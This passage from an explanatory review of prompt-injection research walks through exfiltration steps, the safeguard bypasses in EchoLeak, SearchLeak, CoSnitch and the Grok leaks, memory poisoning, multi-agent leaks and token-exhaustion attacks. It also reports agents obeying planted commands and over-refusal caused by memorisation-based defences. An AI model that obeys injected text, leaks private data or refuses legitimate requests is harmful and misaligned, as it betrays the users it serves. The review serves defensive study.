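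To test ordinary injected commands, the researchers ran 1,000 trials with an agent built on gpt-oss-20b. The user asked the agent to summarize a web page that contained a command to upload a file of fake credentials. The researchers placed the same command in 212 different frames, including some that attributed the next words to the user or to a tool. They measured user-likeness on the command's own tokens before the model generated anything. Attacks succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest-scoring group.

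To check whether some frames were simply better attacks, whatever they did to the hidden states, the researchers fitted a regression that included the role each frame declared. User-likeness still predicted success. Among frames declaring the same role, a rise of 10 percentage points in user-likeness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

It is harder to establish whether role confusion causes the model to obey. The rewording experiment changed the style but kept the argument the same, so it shows that style matters. But style could separately raise the probe's score and make the model more likely to obey, and neither the experiment nor the regression rules this out. A direct test would change the role signal inside the network without changing the text. The 1,000 trials also covered only one model, one command and ten web pages.

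### Perceiving a source and recognising an attack

Ye and colleagues use these results to explain why models do well on standard tests but badly against persistent attackers. Following Wang and colleagues, they distinguish two ways a model can resist a command in a web page. A model with role perception identifies the page as tool output and ignores any command in it, however the attacker words it. A model that relies on attack memorisation refuses because the command resembles attacks from its training, such as requests for files of passwords. It may well obey a new kind of command, or a familiar one in new words. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences depend on memorisation.

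They also think memorisation has a drawback that better training can't remove. Suppose an agent can't tell whether a request to upload a file came from its user or from a web page. If it refuses because uploads look dangerous, it will also refuse a user who wants a backup. The model's judgement of what is allowed then replaces the user's authority. Similarly, a model that learns to resist imitation reasoning by doubting any text that sounds like reasoning, but can't tell its own from an attacker's, has to doubt its own too. It then no longer reliably acts on its conclusions, so its written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what it will do. According to the June write-up, the newest closed models mostly resist imitation reasoning, apparently by judging that the text doesn't sound like their own thinking.

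Wang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 results are some evidence of this drawback. After training on instruction-hierarchy data, the model refused almost every time, even when the developer had lifted the rule.

The argument is strongest for a model with no usable information about sources, but the probes don't show that any model is in that position. A tool tag lowered user-likeness a little in all four models. A model could combine that weak evidence with the content of a request, and treat an upload request as suspicious only when it also seems to come from a web page. A model may also resist in a third way, by ignoring commands unrelated to the user's task, which is roughly how Rahman and Kim explain why GPT-4o ignored openly worded attacks. How much memorisation interferes with legitimate use depends on how often legitimate requests look like attacks, and Ye and colleagues argue the point without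 counting wrongly refused requests.

### Blocking attention to the injected text

Injected tokens can affect a tool call only if attention carries information from them to later tokens. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, May 2026), a paper mainly about automating attacks, also examined this step in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. It used 90 attacks from AgentDojo, of which 28 had succeeded, 30 had partly succeeded and 32 had failed. In layers 31 to 47, the last token before the model's response attended more to the injected text in successful attacks than in failed ones.

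To find out whether this attention mattered, they changed it while the model was generating. An attention head gives each earlier token $j$ a raw score $z_j$ and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The researchers added a bias $b_j$ to the scores of the injected tokens:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(z_j + b_j)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k + b_k)}$$

A bias of $-\infty$ reduces a token's share to zero. The researchers applied it in three ranges of layers and counted how many of the 28 successful attacks no longer produced the malicious tool call.

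| Range | Layers changed | Successful attacks reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 to 47 | 5 | 9 of 28 (32%) |
| 3 to 27 | 7 | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| 51 to 63 | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) |

Chen and colleagues take this as confirmation that the injection takes effect in the middle layers. The effect is in the direction they predicted, but the numbers are small. Even if all four attacks reversed in the early layers were among the nine reversed in the middle layers, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time under an exact test. They also chose the five middle layers because attention there differed most between successful and failed attacks, then tested those layers on attacks from the same evaluation.

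Nineteen of the 28 successful injections still worked under the block, but attention may still have mattered in those cases. The block covered only five layers and only the attention of the latest token, so information from the injected text could still reach the output through other layers, or through tokens in between that already carried it.

Finite biases also changed outcomes. A bias of $-10$, which cuts the injected tokens' weight by a factor of about 22,000 before the shares are recalculated, reversed 10 of the 28 successes. A bias of $+1$ made 5 of the 32 failed attacks succeed, and $+10$ made 15 succeed. So attention to the injected text can change the outcome. But the other 17 attacks still failed even with the enormous extra weight from the $+10$ bias, so attention in these layers isn't enough by itself. Chen and colleagues don't report applying biases to other layers for comparison,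 and they studied only this one model.

### Whether the two accounts fit together

Role confusion and attention could be two stages of one process, though neither paper tests this. If some attention heads learn to retrieve the user's request, they may do so by matching the hidden states typical of user text. Those heads would then also attend to an injected command with similar hidden states, and its content would reach the tool call.

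Chen and colleagues swapped only the last token's hidden state between the first version of each attack and the final version produced by repeated rewriting. Only 4% of outcomes changed in one direction and 7% in the other, and they conclude that rewriting an attack works by redirecting attention, not by changing representations. But Ye and colleagues measure role confusion in the hidden states of the injected tokens, which the swap left alone, so the result may not count against role confusion as an explanation.

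Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared the two signals on the same attacks. For each signal, they computed the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also included PIShield, a probe trained to tell injected inputs from clean ones.

| Signal | Qwen3.6-35B, successful attacks | Qwen3.6-35B, failed attacks | Gemma-4-26B, successful attacks | Gemma-4-26B, failed attacks |
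|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moving to injected text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Injected text resembling system text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention and role confusion were both more pronounced in successful attacks. They may be parts of one process or separate effects of the same wording. To get enough successes, Gupta and Tembey added a claim of authority to some attacks that had first failed. These made up 234 of the 569 attacks that succeeded against Gemma, and the added wording may have raised the scores. PIShield showed the opposite pattern, probably because blatant attacks are easy both to detect and to reject.

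A model can recognise an attack and still fail to reject it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that probes can detect an injection even in models that have had no instruction tuning. Gupta and Tembey cite another of the paper's results, which covers 634 steps at which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of those steps, the model recognised the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action. Role confusion can't fully explain those cases unless the model can recognise a command as suspicious and still give it a user's authority.

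Researchers have since run a more direct test, editing the hidden states rather than the text. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A probe could detect attacks from the first layer of their main test model. The researchers then replaced the last token's hidden state with the average from runs in which the model resisted the attack. This made little difference in the early layers of any model, but in the late layers it reversed 77% to 92% of successful attacks. Those attacks were in the user's message. When the commands were in retrieved documents, the same edit reversed at most 43.3% of successful attacks, and a random edit of the same size worked equally well.

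Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, came closer to editing the role itself. They found a direction in Qwen-2.5-7B's hidden state that separates a command the user wants carried out from the same command inside a note the user wants summarised. Reducing the component along that direction at layer 24 cut attack success from 46% to 26% in a controlled test and left performance on ordinary tasks unchanged. More than half of the successful attacks remained, but this is the best evidence here that a role signal helps cause the model to obey a command.

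The direction may carry more than the role. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues took pairs of prompts, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator, and copied only the component along the role direction from one prompt to the other. In layers 8 to 16 this never changed the model's choice of tool, but in layers 18 to 22 it changed 82% to 98% of choices. Both prompts were genuine user requests and so had the same role, which means that by layers 18 to 22 the direction must also carry information about which tool to call.

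Yu and colleagues also estimated separate directions for different sources, such as tool results and stored memories, either by comparing trusted text with untrusted text or by comparing hijacked runs with runs where the attack failed. Editing along a direction worked best on attacks from the source it came from and worked poorly on attacks from other sources. If that holds in larger models, there may be no single internal signal of authority for a developer to correct.

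## How an injected command becomes a data leak

A model can obey a planted command without giving the attacker any data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Security engineers call this exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone not entitled to it.

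Removing any one of the three prevents the leak. Without private data, there is nothing worth sending. Without untrusted text, the outsider has nowhere to put the command. Without a way to send data out, the model may obey the command, collect the data and even print it in its answer, but only the user will see it. An agent that can't send data out can still do other damage, such as deleting files, which the next section covers.

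Useful agents often need all three, and a single tool can supply them. An email tool reads private mail, receives text from strangers and sends messages. Willison also points to a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The connector could read private code and public problem reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes. Users who combine tools from several vendors can meet all three conditions even if no vendor intended it.

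Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which this kind of attack affected a commercial product, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel that sent data to the attacker. The model remains just as vulnerable to injected commands, so an attacker who finds another channel can steal data again.

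### Four steps from the notes to the outsider

In the meeting-notes example, the theft begins when the assistant opens the notes. This puts the outsider's sentence in the context of an assistant that has already read private data or can look it up.

The assistant then has to select something to steal. The attacker has never seen the user's files and can't name the one they want, but they can describe it, perhaps as any document about salaries. The assistant uses the user's access to search for files that match.

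Next, the model puts the data in a form it can send out. With an email tool, it can attach the document. If the developer has removed that tool, a web address may be enough. An address can contain almost any text after the site's name, and the server that receives the request can log all of it. The model could write an address on the outsider's site that ends in the salary figures, and the outsider would read them in the log, even if no page exists at that address.

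Finally, something has to send the data. If it goes by email, the model makes a tool call. If it is in a web address, the agent might fetch the address, the user might click on it, or the chat window might request it automatically because it looks like the address of an image. In the last case, the model only writes text, and the ordinary software that displays the text sends the data.

The chance that one reading of the notes ends in a leak is the product of the four steps:

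$$P(\text{leak}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{select} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{encode} \mid \text{selected}) \times P(\text{send} \mid \text{encoded})$$

A filter that catches nine in ten planted commands cuts the chance of a leak per attempt by a factor of ten, but the attacker can try again with new wording. If the system has no way to send anything out, the chance is zero whatever the wording.

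### Ways out

| Way out | Where the data travels | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Image | In the address of an image that the chat window loads automatically | Nothing |
| Link | In the address of a link in the answer | Click on it |
| Web request | In an address that the agent fetches | Nothing |
| Message | In an email or chat message that the agent sends | Nothing, unless the software asks for approval |
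| Shared place | In a public code change, document or database table that the outsider can read | Nothing, unless the software asks for approval |

An agent that runs on the provider's servers makes its web requests from there, so the requests might never appear in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on a company's computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a case, ShadowLeak, in which researchers attacked ChatGPT's Deep Research agent while it was connected to a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

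### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security found in early 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the company's own account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the attack step by step. The attack had to get past several barriers, most of which developers regard as good practice.

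| Barrier | What it normally does | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Blocks planted commands before the model reads them | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Retrieval | Fetches only text relevant to the employee's question | One long email covered many common office topics, so some part of it was likely to match |
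| Link filter | Removes outside web links from answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link |
| The employee's click | Lets a person decide whether to open a link | The answer contained an image, which the browser loads automatically |
| List of approved image sites | Stops the browser from loading images from unknown sites | The image's address pointed to an approved Microsoft Teams service, which then fetched the attacker's address |
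| Source references | Show which documents an answer relied on | The email asked the reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons |

Nothing separated the outside email from the company's internal data. Once both were in the context, instructions in the email could direct the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and put it in the image's address. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation" and considers it the core of the attack. The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including chat history and any files Copilot had fetched.

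Aim's researchers built the attack in stages. Their first version required the employee to click a link. They replaced the link with an image to remove the need for a click, but the browser blocked images from the attacker's site. A route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams route didn't require that step. The researchers call the result "zero-click", though the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email.

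Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Aim published the details on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft's recent changes remove the uncommon links and embedded images from incoming outside content. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

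Ravia calls EchoLeak the first prompt injection attack on a widely used AI product that could steal data without the victim doing anything specific. This is easier to defend than Reddy and Gujral's broader claim that EchoLeak is the first known case of an attacker using prompt injection to steal data from a production system. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, and Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. The method wasn't entirely new either. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

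### Copilot and Grok in 2026

The security company Varonis demonstrated three more leaks from Microsoft's assistants in 2026. In each, the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The attacker has put a request to Copilot inside the link, and Copilot runs it as if the user had typed it. Even a model that ignored every command in emails and web pages would therefore probably follow the request.

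In January, Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported on the earliest of these, Reprompt. The attack extracted the user's name, location and details of events from their chat history, and kept running after the user closed the chat.

The June attack, SearchLeak, worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which can search an organisation's mail, calendars and files. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains how the link made Copilot find an email and put its title, which might contain a login code, into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text only once the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image. The list of approved sites included Bing, whose image search fetches any address it receives, so Bing passed the title on to the attacker.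 A year earlier, the EchoLeak attack had used a Teams service as the relay. Microsoft had closed that route, but another approved service could still be used in the same way.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) supports the main points of Varonis's account. It rates the flaw critical, says Microsoft has fully mitigated it, and lists "No" under exploitation. The flaw's score is only 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim has to click. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* checked a reported score of 7.5 against Microsoft's record and the national database, and found 6.5 in both.

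Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes the August attack. Copilot searched a connected Gmail account, then used its web-page summariser to fetch an address containing what it had found. In one test, it retrieved an email with a password in plain text. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix on 18 August 2026. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) places the flaw in "Microsoft 365 Copilot for enterprise", but Microsoft's record lists the product as "Copilot Web", and Varonis calls it Copilot Personal. The difference matters because the enterprise product can search a whole organisation's documents, while the consumer one can reach only the accounts its user has connected.

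Two days after that fix, Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) described a leak from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that Adversa's researchers could still reproduce on 19 August. The user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains encrypted instructions. Input filters can't read these instructions, but Grok can decrypt them by running code. Without asking for confirmation, Grok then opens a web address containing the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt in the conversation.

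Adversa says it told xAI on 3 June, got an acknowledgement without a date for a fix, and heard nothing after two further attempts in August. The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* gives the same timeline, citing Adversa, and adds that SpaceX, which owns xAI, didn't respond to its inquiry. Ars Technica reported on 20 August that Grok was still leaking the data. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes a similar, earlier leak of chat messages and IP addresses, which three consenting Grok users helped to confirm. xAI closed the report of that leak, saying it had no practical impact.

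Adversa's encryption trick also got past the filters of Google's Gemini. Gemini followed the decrypted instructions and produced forbidden text, but the third condition for a leak was missing. Adversa's lead researcher told The Register that the trick didn't steal data because the environment in which Gemini runs code can't reach outside websites.

All these Copilot and Grok leaks are researchers' demonstrations, not confirmed thefts. Microsoft's records list no exploitation, and Varonis says it has seen no evidence of any for CoSnitch. Adversa shows that the Grok attack works but doesn't report that criminals have used it. Thefts could still have gone unnoticed. Varonis points out that CoSnitch's request looks like any other Copilot page request on the network. Microsoft has server logs that outsiders lack, but its public records don't explain how it looked for misuse.

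### Leaks that leave the answer clean

Many safety tests examine only the model's final answer. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests miss by recording which requests reached an attacker's server. At eBay, they built an agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and put a secret in its context. The user always asked the agent to summarize a web page. The agent's software automatically loaded the page's title, description and text into the context, including parts that a human visitor wouldn't see.

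The researchers planted a command in one of four parts of a web page: the title, the description, the body text or the text of a link. The command was to send the secret either whole or in four pieces, and the agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. The researchers ran each of these 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88.1%. In 95% of those runs, the answer it gave the user looked harmless, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed the attack. In 120 further runs with clean pages, the agent never contacted the server, so the requests can't have been random mistakes.

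| How the agent was told to send the secret | Runs that contacted the attacker | Runs whose first request contained detectable secret data |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 238 of 240 (99.2%) | 96.7% |
| In four pieces | 185 of 240 (77.1%) | 26.3% |

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. It also made the attack harder to spot, because a four-character fragment looks like ordinary web traffic. The headline rate counts any contact with the attacker's server, so it overstates how often the whole secret arrived.

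Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attacker's job easy. The secret was already in the context, the system prompt described only the format for tool calls, and the model was small. They argue that stronger models might do worse because such models follow instructions and use tools more reliably. GPT-5.2's resistance to AgentDojo's planted commands suggests that training can outweigh that effect, at least for familiar attacks. The 88.1% result is therefore weak evidence about current commercial agents. The finding that an agent's answer can look normal while its network traffic leaks data probably applies more widely, because an agent can make a tool call and still write a good summary.

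Watching or restricting outgoing traffic avoids this blind spot, but only whoever controls the network that the request leaves from can do it. In ShadowLeak, that was OpenAI, not the user's employer.

### From one agent to another

Developers sometimes divide work among several agents, so that the one reading untrusted text can't send anything itself. This doesn't help if the agents pass the attacker's instructions along. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a common arrangement in which an orchestrator agent assigns tasks to one agent that queries a database and another that sends email.

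The database had a public table of employees and a private table of their social security numbers. The database agent had only the access rights of whoever was using the system, so an attacker without access to the private table couldn't get the numbers by asking for them. Instead, the attacker put a command in a department name in the public table and waited for a user with more access.

When a privileged user asks something harmless, such as which department Mark works in, the database agent reads the planted command. It now has that user's rights, so it can fetch the numbers from the private table. It returns them to the orchestrator with an instruction to forward them, and the orchestrator tells the email agent to send them to the attacker. The access control works as designed, since the user is entitled to the numbers. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent uses one person's authority to carry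 out another's request.

Naik and colleagues ran each of five models 3,000 times, using ten attacks in two versions, five harmless questions and three database sizes. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. The table shows the average number of user queries needed to produce one leak, with ranges covering the three databases.

| Model used for every agent | Attacker knows the database layout | Attacker doesn't know it |
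|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in one database, no leaks in the others | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Hiding the database layout helped only a little. However, the attacks were sometimes noticeable because they caused wrong answers to harmless questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all of these questions correctly without an attack, but only 62% to 76% of them when the database contained one.

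Claude Sonnet 4 often recognised the planted text as suspicious, but an agent that judges requests by their wording can miss an attack that another agent has reworded. When Claude was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the agents below it, the numbers leaked about once in every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the attacker's command, and the paraphrase no longer looked like an attack when it reached Claude.

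Claude was also less reliable at blocking leaks that didn't go through email. In a version without an email agent, the attacker asked for the private numbers to be copied into the public table. With Claude as both orchestrator and database agent, this worked once in every 78 to 500 queries. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that Claude's training taught it to distrust suspicious email addresses in particular.

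An attack that rarely succeeds on any one query can still leak data in a busy system, because it gets many chances. Naik and colleagues note that a rate of 1 in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days, assuming each person makes one relevant query a day. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one leak in those 500 is $1 - (1 - 1/500)^{500}$, or about 63%. The exact rates will have changed, since they come from static attacks on 2025 models.

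### Commands that wait in memory

Some assistants keep notes about a user and load them into later conversations. An attacker who gets a command into those notes does not need the user to open the malicious page again.

CoSnitch included an attack of this kind as well as its crafted link. Varonis published a web page with hidden instructions and asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot returned a normal-looking summary but saved the attacker's instruction to its long-term memory, so the instruction applied in every later conversation. Logging out, changing the password or switching to a new device didn't remove it, because it was stored with the user's account. In one example, Varonis used a planted memory to make Copilot describe a known software flaw as harmless.

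Memory also allows the three conditions for a leak to occur at different times. Suppose the office assistant summarises a stranger's web page on Monday, with no private files open, and saves a command planted in the page to its notes. On Thursday it opens a salary document in a new conversation and loads those notes. The stranger's command is now in the context with the salaries, even though the assistant hasn't read any web page that day. A rule against reading untrusted text and private data in the same conversation wouldn't prevent this unless the software also recorded where each note came from.

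Varonis demonstrated the planted memory and the theft of email separately. It lists forwarding Copilot's output as something a planted memory could do, so a delayed theft that combines the two is plausible, but Varonis didn't demonstrate one. Before the fix, victims could remove the instruction only by finding and deleting it in Copilot's memory settings. Microsoft wrote in its record that customers don't need to do anything, but it didn't mention instructions that attackers may have planted earlier.

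## How crafted input disrupts operations

An attacker who wants to steal data has to get it out of the system, but one who wants to delete a file or open a window only needs an agent that reads their text and has a suitable tool. Blocking images, links and outgoing requests doesn't prevent these actions. Crafted text can also cause harm without any forbidden action, by keeping the agent working so long that its owner runs out of money or other users can't get a response.

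### Actions the user never asked for

In February 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair reported to Google that a calendar invitation could operate the appliances in a victim's home. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes how they put instructions for Google's Gemini assistant in the title of an event and sent it to the victim. The event appeared in the victim's calendar automatically unless the victim had restricted who could add events. When the victim asked Gemini about the week's events, it read the planted title along with the others.

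Google had partly protected Gemini by using separate agents for calendars, email and home devices, which only an orchestrator agent could start. The orchestrator received each agent's output but not its whole context. However, the calendar agent's output included the event titles, so the injected instructions reached the orchestrator. The instructions were to wait for an ordinary phrase such as "thank you" and then use the home agent. When the victim thanked Gemini, it opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. Other versions deleted a calendar event or streamed video of the victim through Zoom. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a malicious event can take effect whenever the victim asks about their calendar, though it doesn't work every time.

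The researchers tried 14 scenarios, only on their own accounts, and rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risk. Their likelihood score covers the equipment, skill and user involvement that an attack needs, but not how often Gemini follows the injected instructions. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them working. It then added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected text. Nassi and colleagues estimate that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. A year later, Gavish wrote for Google's security team that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on" (*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, 2026).

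Confirmation prompts protect only against the actions that trigger them. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that two of Amazon's coding assistants could run some commands, including file searches, without asking the user. An attacker could exploit this with a malicious file if the user had a chat open and the assistant accessed the file.

In July 2025, an outsider got a destructive instruction into Amazon Q Developer. Amazon's cloud business found that the build system for the assistant's editor extension held a GitHub access token with broader rights than it needed (AWS, 2025). The outsider used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon shipped that code in version 1.84.0. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* explains that the code would have called Amazon's command-line agent when the extension started. The aim was to delete the user's files and cloud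 resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025). A syntax error stopped the code from working. Amazon's bulletin, as excerpted in OffSeq's *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild*, says the code changed no customer's environment.

The outsider had attacked through the software supply chain, not through a document the model read. The agent would presumably have treated the instruction as the user's own, as with the crafted Copilot links, so training it to ignore commands in web pages and tool results wouldn't have helped.

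An attack in May 2026 did cause a loss. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker posted a Morse code message on the social network X. Grok and a second agent, Bankrbot, then transferred 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency, worth $150,000 to $200,000, out of a wallet. The OECD labels this summary as AI-generated, so the details are less certain than those of the Amazon case.

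Other attackers ask for much less. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a web page disguised as documentation for a Python library. It contained instructions, hidden from human visitors, for agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The attacker presented the purchase as a routine step in the user's task, an approach also used in the most successful pages in Rahman and Kim's experiment.

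Zscaler, a security company, tested the page on an agent that had browsing and payment tools but no spending limit or real money. Of the 26 models it tried, four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but for larger sums than the page requested, so there is no evidence that the page tricked any real agent. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Amit Banker, Zscaler's research director, suspects the attackers kept their prices between $1 and $5 to stay within agents' spending limits. If so, a spending limit can stop a $150,000 transfer but would not stop payments this small.

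### What people plant on web pages

Disruption is a much more common aim than data theft, at least among openly worded injections. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two further databases of internet servers for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They confirmed 15,387 planted instructions, of which 8,894 were meant to disrupt or degrade a system. Most of those were requests for meaningless output, such as strings of random numbers, and only 157 contained destructive commands. Of all 15,387 instructions, 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system prompt.

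About 78% of the planted instructions came from the websites' own operators, who mainly targeted the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Much of this attempted disruption is therefore a protest by site owners against scraping. The instructions rarely worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

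The search looked for 3,963 known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. It would probably miss a page that presents a payment as a routine step, so it can't show how common the more effective kind of attack is. The researchers also discarded about half of their matches as false alarms. Google had the same problem in its scan, because research papers and security articles quote injections. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's findings, which included pages with commands to delete every file on the user's machine. Google considered these unlikely to succeed and thought most of their authors were playing pranks or experimenting. It also measured a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026.

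### Why a reply has no natural upper cost

A language model writes until it predicts a token that marks the end of its reply, or until the surrounding software cuts it off. The model's predictions depend on the context, so someone who writes part of the context can make the reply longer.

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why long replies use so much computing power and memory. The model processes the whole input in one pass, then needs another full pass for every token it writes. It also stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far in memory, in the key-value cache. A long reply therefore takes up resources that other users' requests need.

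Reasoning models add to this by writing out their working before they answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of one request as

$$C \approx \kappa\,(L_{in} + L_{reason} + L_{out})$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost per token and the three lengths count the tokens in the input, the reasoning and the answer. The person asking controls $L_{in}$ directly, but the model determines $L_{reason}$ as it goes along. On a flat-fee subscription, the provider pays for the extra reasoning.

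Both papers study short prompts that make a model write for a very long time. These aren't strictly prompt injections, because the attacker is an ordinary user asking their own question and no one's instructions are overruled. Li and colleagues tried their prompts on commercial services based on GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models. To measure the harm to other users, they attacked their own server, which had 16 AI chips. As few as five requests a minute could seriously degrade the service. At worst, response times rose a hundredfold, throughput fell to 1% of normal, or the server failed completely. The same few requests would do much less harm to a large provider, which has far more hardware.

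Liu and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The reasoning models wrote an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens per attack. The attack prompts produced six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary questions did. The paper's headline figure of 286.7 times is larger because it compares the length of the output with that of the attacker's prompt, and even ordinary questions get answers much longer than themselves. In a simulation with replies capped at 32,000 tokens, hostile requests made up 10% of the traffic and took 64.3% of the computing time. Filters are unlikely to help much because the prompts read like ordinary hard problems. Checks on both the prompt and the output caught 1.6% of them.

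### Tool calls that still end in the right answer

A cap on reply length limits both of these attacks. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) got around the cap by spreading the work over many replies. If each reply can contain at most $M$ tokens, an agent that makes $n$ replies can still write up to $nM$ tokens.

In one attack, the attacker controls a server that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The server delays the real result, so the agent keeps calling the same tool and writes a long message each time. Eventually the server returns the correct result, and the agent answers the user's question. Because the answer is good, the user has no reason to suspect an attack until they are billed for the long messages.

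The researchers tested six models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large, on 464 questions that each needed a single tool. They used a simulated agent on one machine with eight GPUs and capped each reply at 16,384 tokens. On one of the two question sets, a malicious server made Llama write an average of 81,830 tokens per question, equal to about five maximum-length replies, up from 260 with a normal server. Llama completed 96.2% of tasks under attack and 98.1% without.

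The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large, which wrote 57,255 tokens instead of 87. That ratio is so high partly because the output without the attack was so short, and a longer output could not be multiplied as many times. The smallest increase for any model was about 66-fold. The attack also filled 35% to 74% of the key-value cache, which left less memory for other users.

### The price of resending the context

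Output is only part of an agent's cost. Because the agent program typically resends the whole context at every turn, the model processes each tool result again on every later turn. Suppose the context starts with $c$ tokens and grows by $d$ per turn. Turn $i$ then sends $c + (i-1)d$ tokens, and $n$ turns send

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(c + (i-1)d\big) = nc + \frac{d\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

With $c = 5{,}000$ and $d = 2{,}000$, five turns use 45,000 input tokens and fifty turns use 2.7 million. Ten times as many turns use sixty times as many tokens because the second term grows with the square of $n$.

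In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula and show the effect in a small experiment. They added 400 tokens of padding to the first tool result an agent received. The input to each of the next three calls grew by 404 to 407 tokens, even though the later results had no padding. When they padded every result, the excess rose from 404 to 812 and then to 1,214 tokens.

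Providers can reduce this cost by caching. If a new request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored computation and charge less for those tokens. The table shows the effect, assuming for illustration that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

| Turns | Input tokens sent | New tokens | Cost in full-price tokens, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
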